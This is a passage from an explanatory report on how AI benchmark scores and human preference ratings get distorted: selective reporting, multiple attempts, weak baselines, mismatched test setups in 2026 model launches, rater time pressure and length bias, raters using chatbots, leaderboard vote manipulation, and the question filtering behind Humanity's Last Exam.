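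*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this kind of selection by comparing models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that laboratories had reported with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting. This counts against the most cynical view, but the test could easily miss a laboratory that publishes its good scores on a benchmark and omits its bad ones, because it counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight laboratories had published a score on it even once.

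### One model, five scores

Suppose a coding benchmark has 100 tasks. On each attempt, a model has a 90% chance of solving any one of the first 40 tasks, a 50% chance for the next 40, and a 5% chance for the last 20. With one attempt at each task, it will solve 57 on average (36 + 20 + 1).

| What the developer reports | Typical score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 57% |
| The best of four complete runs | 61% |
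| Tasks solved in at least one of four attempts | 81% |
| One attempt, without the 20 hardest tasks | 70% |
| At least one of four attempts, without the 20 hardest tasks | 97% |

Reporting the best of several complete runs raises the score only through luck, by about four points here. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds raises it much more, because a model that solves a task half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. This second method is reasonable if users can easily see which attempt worked, but it is misleading when the result is compared with a rival's score from a single attempt.

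*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, is a good example of reporting both one-attempt and four-attempt scores. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI put the single-attempt scores in its main table. If it had compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score, the lead would have grown from 32 percentage points to 43.

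Changing a test's tasks can have a similar effect. Princeton's *Provider*, a page of independent results for Google's models, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original version of an airline customer-service test and 71.8% on a cleaned version. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 59.0% on the cleaned version. A table that mixed the two versions could show Flash ahead of Pro, although Pro leads by almost 13 points on the cleaned version.

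### Weak baselines in research papers

Researchers who propose a new method have to show that it beats an older one, known as the baseline. Both methods have settings chosen before training, such as how much the model changes in response to errors. Researchers usually try several combinations of settings, pick the one that does best on separate validation data, and report that version's test score.

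Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, examined how the number of combinations affects the comparison. Their method uses the scores from every combination a researcher has tried to estimate the best score to expect from *n* random tries:

expected best = sum over scores *v* of *v* × [P(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(score < *v*)ⁿ]

If three combinations scored 38%, 39% and 40%, one random try would score 39% on average. The best of two random tries would average 39.4%, because it would be 40% with probability 5/9, 39% with probability 3/9 and 38% with probability 1/9.

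Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored higher if researchers tried fewer than about ten combinations of settings, and a neural network scored higher if they tried more. Supporters of either method could have published an accurate experiment in which it won. Dodge and colleagues also examined a case where a team had compared its own model with three others. They estimated that matching the published scores would take about 20 tries for the team's own model but only two for its simplest baseline. All the models did substantially better with more tuning, and which one scored highest depended on the number of tries.

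*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula is biased and tends to give estimates that are too low. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) compared three such formulas and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions than the unbiased one about which model was better. The dispute affects the exact curves more than the basic point that a comparison means little if readers don't know how much effort went into each model.

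Readers seldom knew how many settings researchers had tried. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. They found that 74% gave at least some of the settings that produced the best result, but only 10% gave the number of combinations tried. None reported everything on the team's checklist. The team praised researchers who had extended Google's language model BERT for reporting the best of 20 or 100 random starting points and also publishing the whole spread of results.

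In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) measured the effect of weak baselines on metric learning, a field that trains models to judge how similar two images are. Papers had claimed improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues retested it alongside 13 other methods, most much newer. They gave every method the same neural network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on data separate from the test, and averaged ten training runs.

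Under equal conditions, most of the reported progress over the 2006 method disappeared. On photographs of birds, that method found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than any newer method. On photographs of cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer one. The conditions suited some methods better than others, since one called FastAP improved a lot when the team processed more images at a time. But this can hardly explain why claims of doubled accuracy shrank to gains of a few percentage points.

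Much of the original gap between the old and new methods came from copied baseline figures. Some of these low figures seem to go back to a 2016 paper that had implemented the old methods badly, and most later researchers cited low figures instead of running the old methods themselves. One widely cited paper had also used a stronger neural network than its competitors. Most teams checked accuracy on the test images during training and reported the best result.

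None of this required anyone to lie, and the scores were probably accurate records of what each team had run. The research still suffered, because teams kept inventing methods that were little better than the old ones and, as Musgrave and colleagues point out, any theory explaining a nonexistent gain must be wrong.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists more than 40 ways, short of fraud, to get a flattering result. Many are specific to language models. The list is useful to sceptical readers, but it doesn't show how common each practice is.

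### Baidu's extra submissions

In 2015, a team at the Chinese company Baidu broke the submission rules of the ImageNet challenge. In May, Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82%. Contestants sent their answers to a server for marking, and the organisers allowed two submissions a week. In June, the organisers announced that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48.

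The organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the scientist who had led the work. The cheating may not have helped Baidu much. With 100,000 test images, picking the luckiest of 200 equally good entries would lower the error rate by at most about 0.2 points, compared with Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. A team that learned from each result could have gained more.

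The organisers could prove the violation because they had limited the number of submissions and their server counted them. A developer that tests 200 versions of a model on its own computers doesn't break any rule.

### What developers disclose now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and checked whether each entry had the minimum details needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At least one of these details was missing from 96.5% of entries. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, every entry lacked the plan and limits of the test.

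Developers disclosed less than outsiders. Where both had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers' contained none. This comparison probably exaggerates how little developers disclose, because the data came from existing databases and leaderboards, which may have missed details that a developer gave in a footnote or a separate document.

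### The September 2026 launches

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model in the first days of September 2026, all with scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 got 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. The top three scores were within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks.

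Meta ran its own model on DeepSWE but took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, which Epoch AI says averages four runs of the whole test. The figures therefore did not come from one controlled experiment. Reusing published scores is a sensible way to save money, but a company can search for the best setup for its own model while its rivals' scores come from a standard one.

The tables disagreed most on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported 18.1%, Anthropic 19.6% and Meta 46.7%. Meta gave its rivals' models far higher scores than the rivals did, so it was evidently not trying to make them look bad. The companies had probably used different versions of the test or different setups, and comparing scores from different tables would not have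 shown which model was better.

OpenAI's table showed scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. Sol's score came from the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, while Astra's came from a setup that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, ran Astra with both setups. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra's score with the standard setup as 62.7%.

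A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's setup, so this was not falsification. But the two numbers still misled reporters at The Next Web (2026), which repeated them without the caveat and then corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That article gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had good reason to know how much the setup mattered, because in July it had reported that the same memory features raised Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

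OpenAI noted below its tables that scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it had tried several levels of reasoning and published the best score. The choice of level made little difference with OpenAI's setup, where ARC Prize's runs of Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, with 98.6% at the highest effort level. With the standard setup, however, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

OpenAI changed five scores in its announcement after publishing it, according to The Next Web, which cites Fortune's comparison of saved copies. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, for example, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Most changes favoured Astra, though two of Anthropic's health scores went up. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI defended such revisions as normal in the last hours before a launch,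 when the model and its setup are still changing. But he thought companies should say what they had changed.

OpenAI's announcement also included some comparisons that Astra lost. Its table showed Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1 on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### When outsiders repeat the test

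Outsiders often get lower scores than developers do, according to a review of the evidence in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *GardenBench* (2026) recounts an older case in which Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU and outside researchers measured 65.2%. Both had put five worked examples in the prompt, so the number of examples can't explain the gap.

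Some gaps between reported and independent scores arise because the testers used different modes of the same model. *Life After Llama* reports that Artificial Analysis measured an earlier Muse Spark at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Meta reported 58% using the model's contemplating mode. Both figures may be right, but only the lower one applies to the ordinary thinking mode.

Outside reruns of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, matched Google's score for one recent model and fell below it for another. Digital Applied (2026) says that Artificial Analysis got 76.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, exactly Google's figure. For the later Gemini 3.8 Flash, IntuitionLabs cites an outside result of 81.3%, compared with Google's 89.4% to 90.8%. Both accounts are second-hand, so they are weak evidence about Google, but they suggest that a developer's score can sometimes be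 reproduced exactly.

In Reuel and colleagues' data, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, so most scores could not be checked against another organisation's. Different organisations had reported on the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in just over half of those groups the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for chance variation, which can easily exceed it on a small benchmark.

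### The case for a developer's own setup

Developers have a serious argument for choosing their own test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text grew too long. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise old material, and the company trains its models to work that way. A customer who wants to know what the product can do learns more from the 38.3% Sol scored with those settings than from the 13.3% it scored under the standard setup.

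The software around a model can greatly affect its score. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. A single fixed setup would also favour the models that happened to suit it, as the metric-learning tests did.

ARC Prize accepts that its standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while its other setup measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A developer should be free to show its model at its best, but it should then show rival models and its own older models at their best too. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* set a fair rule for an earlier launch. For each rival model, Meta used the better of the developer's reported score and Meta's own measured score, and it used the highest reasoning effort for every model.

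Some companies disclose their conditions clearly. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash says that the company's scores came from single attempts unless it noted otherwise, that it averaged several trials on small benchmarks, and that most scores for rival models came from the rivals themselves. Footnotes like these protect careful readers, but headlines and sales presentations leave them out.

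### Reporting rules, reruns and audit trails

Fixed reporting rules are the easiest remedy, because developers already know their own settings and only have to write them down. El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols" when they evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, but specifies little about what those protocols should contain.

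Researchers have proposed many voluntary rules for reporting evaluations. *EvalCards* (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the shortcomings of evaluation reporting. Reuel and colleagues say that developers and researchers have not widely adopted voluntary reporting checklists. Their own system fills in what it can from existing sources and shows readers what is missing.

A list of settings would not show how many others the developer had tried. Developers would also have to report the number of runs, as Dodge and colleagues asked, or announce in advance which run would count. None of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' data had a link to such a plan.

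Independent reruns give better protection but cost more. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort in both setups, and the 12 runs it lists cost about $358,500 in total for one model on one benchmark. It doesn't say who paid. If developers pay, the testers depend on the companies they are checking, as Arena does. Buyers have a better motive for wanting accurate scores, but each would prefer that somebody else paid, since everyone can read a published result. This is a good argument for public or charitable funding. ARC Prize now plans to publish the results from both setups side by side, which would have prevented the confusion over Astra.

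Ganhotra proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard. It would record checks for leaked answers, how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and how much uncertainty remains. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It did not describe the tasks or give scores for other companies' models.

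His proposal deals mainly with faults in the benchmark. Even with a flawless benchmark, a results table can mislead if a company gives its own model four attempts and its rivals one, so the trail would also need to cover attempts, setups and discarded runs. The trail would also be expensive to produce. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers to cover little more than a quarter of the benchmark. Few university groups could afford that for the benchmarks they build. The large laboratories could, but they would have a conflict of interest because they use these benchmarks to advertise their own models.

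## How pay, time limits and tiredness change what raters record

A developer can disclose every attempt and setting and still publish a misleading score if the raters who judged the answers were careless. Many raters are paid, and some work under a time limit. Developers also train models on raters' judgements, so a rater's shortcuts can affect a product as well as a ranking.

### One judgement, from task to dataset

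*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI to do their old jobs, includes an account by a writer under the pseudonym Katya of working for Mercor. The company sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Katya had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Her first project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. On the next one, she rated how well a chatbot followed instructions in conversations with real users and whether its tone was suitable. She started on a Sunday evening and, afraid that this work would disappear too, worked until she had to sleep.

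Google's Gemini raters used to be told to skip any prompt that needed expertise they lacked, Android Authority reports. Raters paid for each finished task lose money when they follow a rule like that.

Nobody can easily check whether a rating of a chatbot's tone is right, so companies check the rater instead. They time the work and track activity on the rater's computer. They also slip in questions whose answers they already know, and compare each rater's answers with other people's. Raters who do badly may lose work or have their answers thrown out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them, dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

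A rater can satisfy all of these measures without reading carefully.

| What the company measures | How a rater can satisfy it with less care |
|---|---|
| Time per task | Skim the answers and go with a first impression |
| Activity on the computer | Keep the mouse moving and avoid tasks with a lot of reading |
| Check questions | Learn to recognise them, or rely on their being easy |
| Agreement with other raters | Pick the answer that others will probably pick |
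| Written explanations | Get a chatbot to write them |

Suppose a company hides ten check questions among 100 comparisons and keeps every rater who gets at least eight right. A rater who picks at random has about a 5% chance of passing. But one who reads half of the comparisons properly and guesses the rest has a 75% chance of getting each check question right, and about a 53% chance of passing. Check questions need answers that nobody disputes, so they tend to be easier than the real work, and a rater who skims everything could pass even more often.

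Agreement scores can make careful raters look unreliable. If most raters pick the longer answer without reading to the end, they will agree with each other more often than with a rater who reads both answers and prefers the shorter one.

### Telling tiredness, haste and taste apart

Poor ratings can come from tiredness, haste or a taste for long answers, and Campbell's law covers only some of these cases. Tiredness doesn't depend on incentives, so even a volunteer's judgement can get worse over a long session and recover after a rest. Haste fits the law when a piece rate or a time quota causes it. In that case, changing the pay or the time limit should change how much raters rush, even on the first task of the day. Raters with a taste for long answers should still prefer them when rested and given plenty of time, but their choices should change if the length of the answers changes.

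The best test would randomly assign raters to different pay schemes and time limits, shuffle the tasks so that later ones are no harder, and vary the length of the answers independently of their quality. Researchers have mostly studied these factors one at a time.

### Time targets at rating firms

*digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes how a worker adapted to a flawed productivity score. The worker, a former government employee, began doing small jobs for an AI training site in late 2025, mostly matching images and writing prompts. Software on his laptop scored his productivity by how much he moved the mouse, so reading a long passage registered as idleness. A score below 65% could restrict his access to work. He got into the habit of moving the mouse while he read, and he stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos, much as the employment offices Campbell described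 had concentrated on the easiest applicants.

The tasks had timers too. If Salomons ran over, the tool could give his work to somebody else, and he says he had to rush although he is quick with a computer. His account shows both halves of Campbell's law, because the mouse score stopped measuring work and he chose his tasks to suit the score. But he is one worker at one company, which he does not name, and he saw only a small part of the process.

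Raters who worked on Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian in 2025 that their deadlines kept getting tighter. One said that her time for each task shrank from 30 minutes to 15, according to the extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Most people can read 500 words in two or three minutes, so the shorter limit probably mainly reduced her time for checking facts. In 2023, raters at Google's contractors already had as little as three minutes for some tasks on its earlier chatbot, Bard, according to a Bloomberg report described in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

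Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports Google's reply that raters' outside feedback helps measure how well its systems work, but that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google thus responded to the claim that raters shape Gemini directly, but didn't address whether 15 minutes is enough. Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, it needs them to be accurate. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic's workers support Google engineers on projects including Gemini; GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine.

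*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, also covers time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. A union has an interest in collecting complaints, but the workers who spoke to journalists complained of similar pressure. None of these accounts compares ratings that people made in 30 minutes with ratings they made in 15, so they are much better evidence that raters were under pressure than that the pressure made their ratings worse.

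### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Ratings can also get worse when raters aren't paid to hurry. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students received the university's hourly rate, and the software recorded the time of every label.

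The team measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which allows for the agreement that random labelling would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of possible labels. With five labels, two people choosing at random would agree 20% of the time. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that any two students gave the same label to about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale, so a reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that the later labels were much less consistent.

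Haste doesn't explain the decline in agreement very well. The students' typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

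Abdulmumin and colleagues think that the students became less engaged. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and the average run of identical labels for all three grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. A slightly different mix of labels in the later batches could account for part of the increase, which weakens this evidence. Even with perfect attention, runs would average about 1.6 labels if tweets with the dataset's overall mix arrived in random order.

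The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and end-of-semester preparation, and the students spread their work over more days.

It's hard to know whether the gap in time caused the disagreement. The students labelled the early batches closest together, so the gap's apparent effect may partly reflect other things that changed during the project. The software hid the students' labels from each other, but students working at the same time could still have discussed a tweet. There was also no list of correct labels, so better agreement might not mean better labels. The decline shows that hourly pay does not guarantee consistent work. Tiredness or boredom is a plausible cause, but competing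 demands on the students' time could also have caused it.

### Seven readers on a flat fee

Low agreement alone doesn't prove that raters are tired. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by AI models, answering six questions about each pair. Any two of them agreed on only 53.8% of the answers, when guessing would produce 50%. Yet four students reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought tiredness would have changed their answers and two said "maybe". The students also kept a steady pace.

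People don't always notice their own tiredness, and seven is a very small group. But the disagreement is better explained by the stories in the new pairs being much closer in quality than those an earlier group had rated. That group used the same scale and agreed well. The new readers' comments also suggest that they valued different things, such as a clear story or emotional depth.

Each reader received $100 for the whole job, so working faster raised their hourly pay, as it does with a piece rate. At the typical pace of 5.2 minutes per pair, the job would take a little over five hours and pay about $19 an hour. The fastest reader averaged 131 seconds per pair, earning about $46 an hour.

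The researchers kept this reader's answers, partly because the reader was an English student with professional reading experience. They also found that leaving the reader out changed the results by only 2–4 percentage points, about as much as leaving out some of the other readers. This check is not very strong, because when agreement is this close to chance, removing someone who had clicked at random might not change the results much either.

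### The same people, three days later

Some inconsistency is normal even in short, reasonably paid work. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes, comparing answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 judgements without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

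A simple model can roughly estimate how much error this implies. If each person has a fixed preference but records the opposite with probability *e*, two judgements will match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². This equals 68% when *e* is 0.2, so one judgement in five would be wrong. The model ignores ties and genuine changes of mind, and ten people can't establish a general rate. Still, a company that treats every inconsistent rater as careless will probably remove many who are doing their best.

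Raters' random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that stressful working conditions could instead push many raters' preferences in the same direction. Those errors would not cancel out, and a model trained on the preferences would learn the distortion.

If rested raters preferred the more accurate of two answers 60% of the time, strained raters preferred it only 40% of the time, and strained raters supplied 60% of the judgements, the accurate answer would win just 48% overall. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would only make the wrong result look more certain. Agreement scores might not reveal the problem, because strained raters could agree with each other.

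This is a hypothesis. The paper offers five predictions and an audit plan, but it does not test whether the effect exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label or moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who rank chatbot answers.

### The pull of longer answers

The evidence about taste is better, because researchers can change the answers and show them to the same raters. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared AI-written legal work designed to be excellent, good or intermediate. The version designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers might have been choosing by length.

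To check this, the team replaced the weaker answer in some pairs with a new version longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers came back and judged 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part *L* that goes with length and a part *Q* that goes with everything else. They assumed that being shorter hurts the excellent answer exactly as much as being longer had helped it:

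before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *L* = 13.3, so *Q* = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage, or about 66%, though the plausible range is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

This doesn't prove that two-thirds of the lawyers' preference was bias. A longer legal memo may cover more of the points a client needs, and rewriting the weaker answers to a set length may have improved them in other ways. The lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, so they may have been responding to which answer was longer, not how much longer it was.

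A strict time quota can't explain these results. The instructions encouraged lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, but the typical comparison took under two minutes. Some of the lawyers in the wider study were also unpaid. Busy people may still take shortcuts, such as judging by length.

The lawyers also scored some answers against detailed checklists. This took 4.7 minutes per answer, and the better answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Since the better answer was nearly always the longer one, the checklists evidently favoured longer answers much less. But they may also have missed real differences in quality, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

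### When raters use chatbots

Paying workers by the task gives them a reason to let AI do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on records of typing and pasting and a program that detects AI-written text. Chatbots could already write summaries well, so the figure may not apply to people who only click on the better of two answers.

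Veselovsky and other colleagues later ran a larger experiment and estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when the instructions did not mention them. Asking workers not to use them, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut this by about half. But workers who were asked not to use language models wrote summaries with fewer of the important terms. Summaries written with language models tended to be good but very similar to each other.

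The practice has since reached companies that build the chatbots. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The dismissals show that some raters use AI for their work, but not how many.

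Besides protecting the quality of the ratings, such a ban may be meant to protect users' privacy. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) found from leaked documents that some people who help to improve OpenAI's models read real users' conversations, which can contain sensitive information. Pasting those conversations into an outside tool could expose them.

The short-story study suggests how AI ratings could distort a dataset. Its automatic judge chose the reasoning model's story in 89% of comparisons, and the seven readers chose it in 58%. If two of the readers had secretly used that judge, the group's figure would have been about 67%. The readers would probably also have agreed with each other more often, since the two cheating would have given identical answers. A company that assessed raters by how often they agreed could therefore reward the ones who cheated.

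### Voters on public leaderboards

Visitors who vote on Arena are also raters, but they have no pay, quotas or supervisors. They have no financial reason to rush, and nobody can withhold work from them if they are careless. The larger risk is that someone with a stake in the result will vote repeatedly for one model. Campbell warned of similar "ballot-box stuffing" in surveys that count toward decisions.

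Under Arena's rating method, a model that has won half of 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents would gain about 11 points from 100 wins from dishonest votes. If it already had 27,000 votes, the same 100 wins would add little more than one point. New models' scores are therefore the easiest to raise this way, and journalists and customers are most interested in a model's score when it is new.

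Arena hides the models' names and chooses the pairs, which makes cheating harder. If it had 200 models and showed them equally often, someone trying to promote one model would see it in about one battle in 100, and would need about 10,000 battles to get 100 chances to vote for it. But researchers showed in 2025 that software can usually recognise a model from its answers, and that votes in other battles can also help, such as by pushing down rivals. Their simulations suggested that between a few hundred and about a thousand well-chosen votes could move a model up several places. Other researchers found that removing a handful of genuine votes from tens of thousands could change which model came first.

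These results show that close rankings are fragile, but they are not evidence that any developer has bought or faked votes. Most of the attacks took place in simulations rather than on the live site, and one of the teams worked with Arena's staff to make manipulation harder.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-tested way to reduce AI-written work is to tell people not to use AI and make copying difficult, which roughly halved AI use in an experiment. Changing the length of answers is a good way to find out whether raters are choosing by length. This doesn't remove the preference, but developers can use the result to judge how far to trust a score.

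Repeat judgements work even when nobody knows the right answer, and they can separate strong preferences from weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used the results of repeat judgements to justify testing its method only on clear preferences, which left 291 of the 673 judgements in which people had preferred one answer. Discarding so much data is wasteful, and it removes the close cases, where better measurement is most needed. Repeat judgements also fail to catch consistent biases, such as always picking the longer answer.

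Hidden check questions can catch raters who click at random, but they are much less likely to catch those who skim, and they won't catch a shared preference for long answers. The researchers who dropped 151 judgements did not report whether the remaining ones were more accurate than the full set.

Shorter sessions are sensible but largely untested in these studies. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that everyone finish a batch within about 48 hours. At the students' speeds, 500 tweets would take about one to three hours, so this limit would not rush anyone. But the team did not test it, and it would not help if the problem was coursework or boredom. They also suggest watching for long runs of the same label, repeating a few fixed items in every batch, and publishing agreement for each batch separately. Publishing those figures would take almost no effort, and readers would have seen the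 decline, which is not visible in the overall score of 0.76.

Hourly pay removes one reason to rush, but a time limit can create another. Futurism reports that GlobalLogic's raters in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour and still faced shrinking time limits. The Setswana students were also paid by the hour, and their agreement still fell. Neither case included a comparison group on piece rates, so these cases don't show whether hourly pay helps. A rating company could test the effect of time limits quite easily by giving the same tasks to two randomly chosen groups, one with 30 minutes and the other with 15, and asking specialists who didn't know the time limits to check a sample from each.

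## What happens when people are paid to make models fail

Some people who test AI earn more when a model does badly, such as those who win prizes for stumping it. They gain from a score that is too low, whereas a developer gains from one that is too high. Campbell's law would predict that both incentives distort the scores. When failures are rewarded, people may count ones that aren't real, such as a right answer marked wrong, or ones that hardly matter. The testing itself can also get worse if question writers hunt for trivia or red-teamers keep repeating one easy find.

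### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI launched it in January 2025 because MMLU, an earlier benchmark, had become too easy to separate the leading models.

Question writers competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted into the benchmark could also become a co-author of the paper, which *Nature* published as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Many academics probably valued co-authorship more than a $500 prize.

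A question reached a human reviewer only if AI models had failed it. An automatic check tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

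Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve their questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the best ones. But reviewers didn't have to confirm that answers were right. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that they were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each writer's explanation. The organisers explain in *Nature* that many questions were too specialised for reviewers to verify fully.

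### Why the filter keeps wrong answers

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, and the official answer is wrong for 50 of them. The models solve 85% of the other 950, so the filter removes those and leaves about 142. When a model correctly answers one of the 50 faulty questions, its answer doesn't match the official one, so the filter records a failure and keeps the question. Nearly all 50 stay. Although nobody cheated, the share of faulty questions has risen from 5% of the original 1,000 to about 26% of the remaining 192.

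The 5% and the 85% are invented, but 19% of the questions in the example get through, about the same as the real figure of 13,000 out of 70,000. The real figure counts attempts, and some writers probably tried several versions of one question. If reviewers then catch half of the faulty questions and reject no sound ones, about 15% of the exam questions will still be faulty.

The share of faulty questions rises as models improve. If the models could solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 sound ones would survive, and more than half of the filtered set would be faulty.

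A question writer who sees several models agree on a different answer ought to recheck the answer key, but the prize gives the writer a reason to submit the question without doing so.

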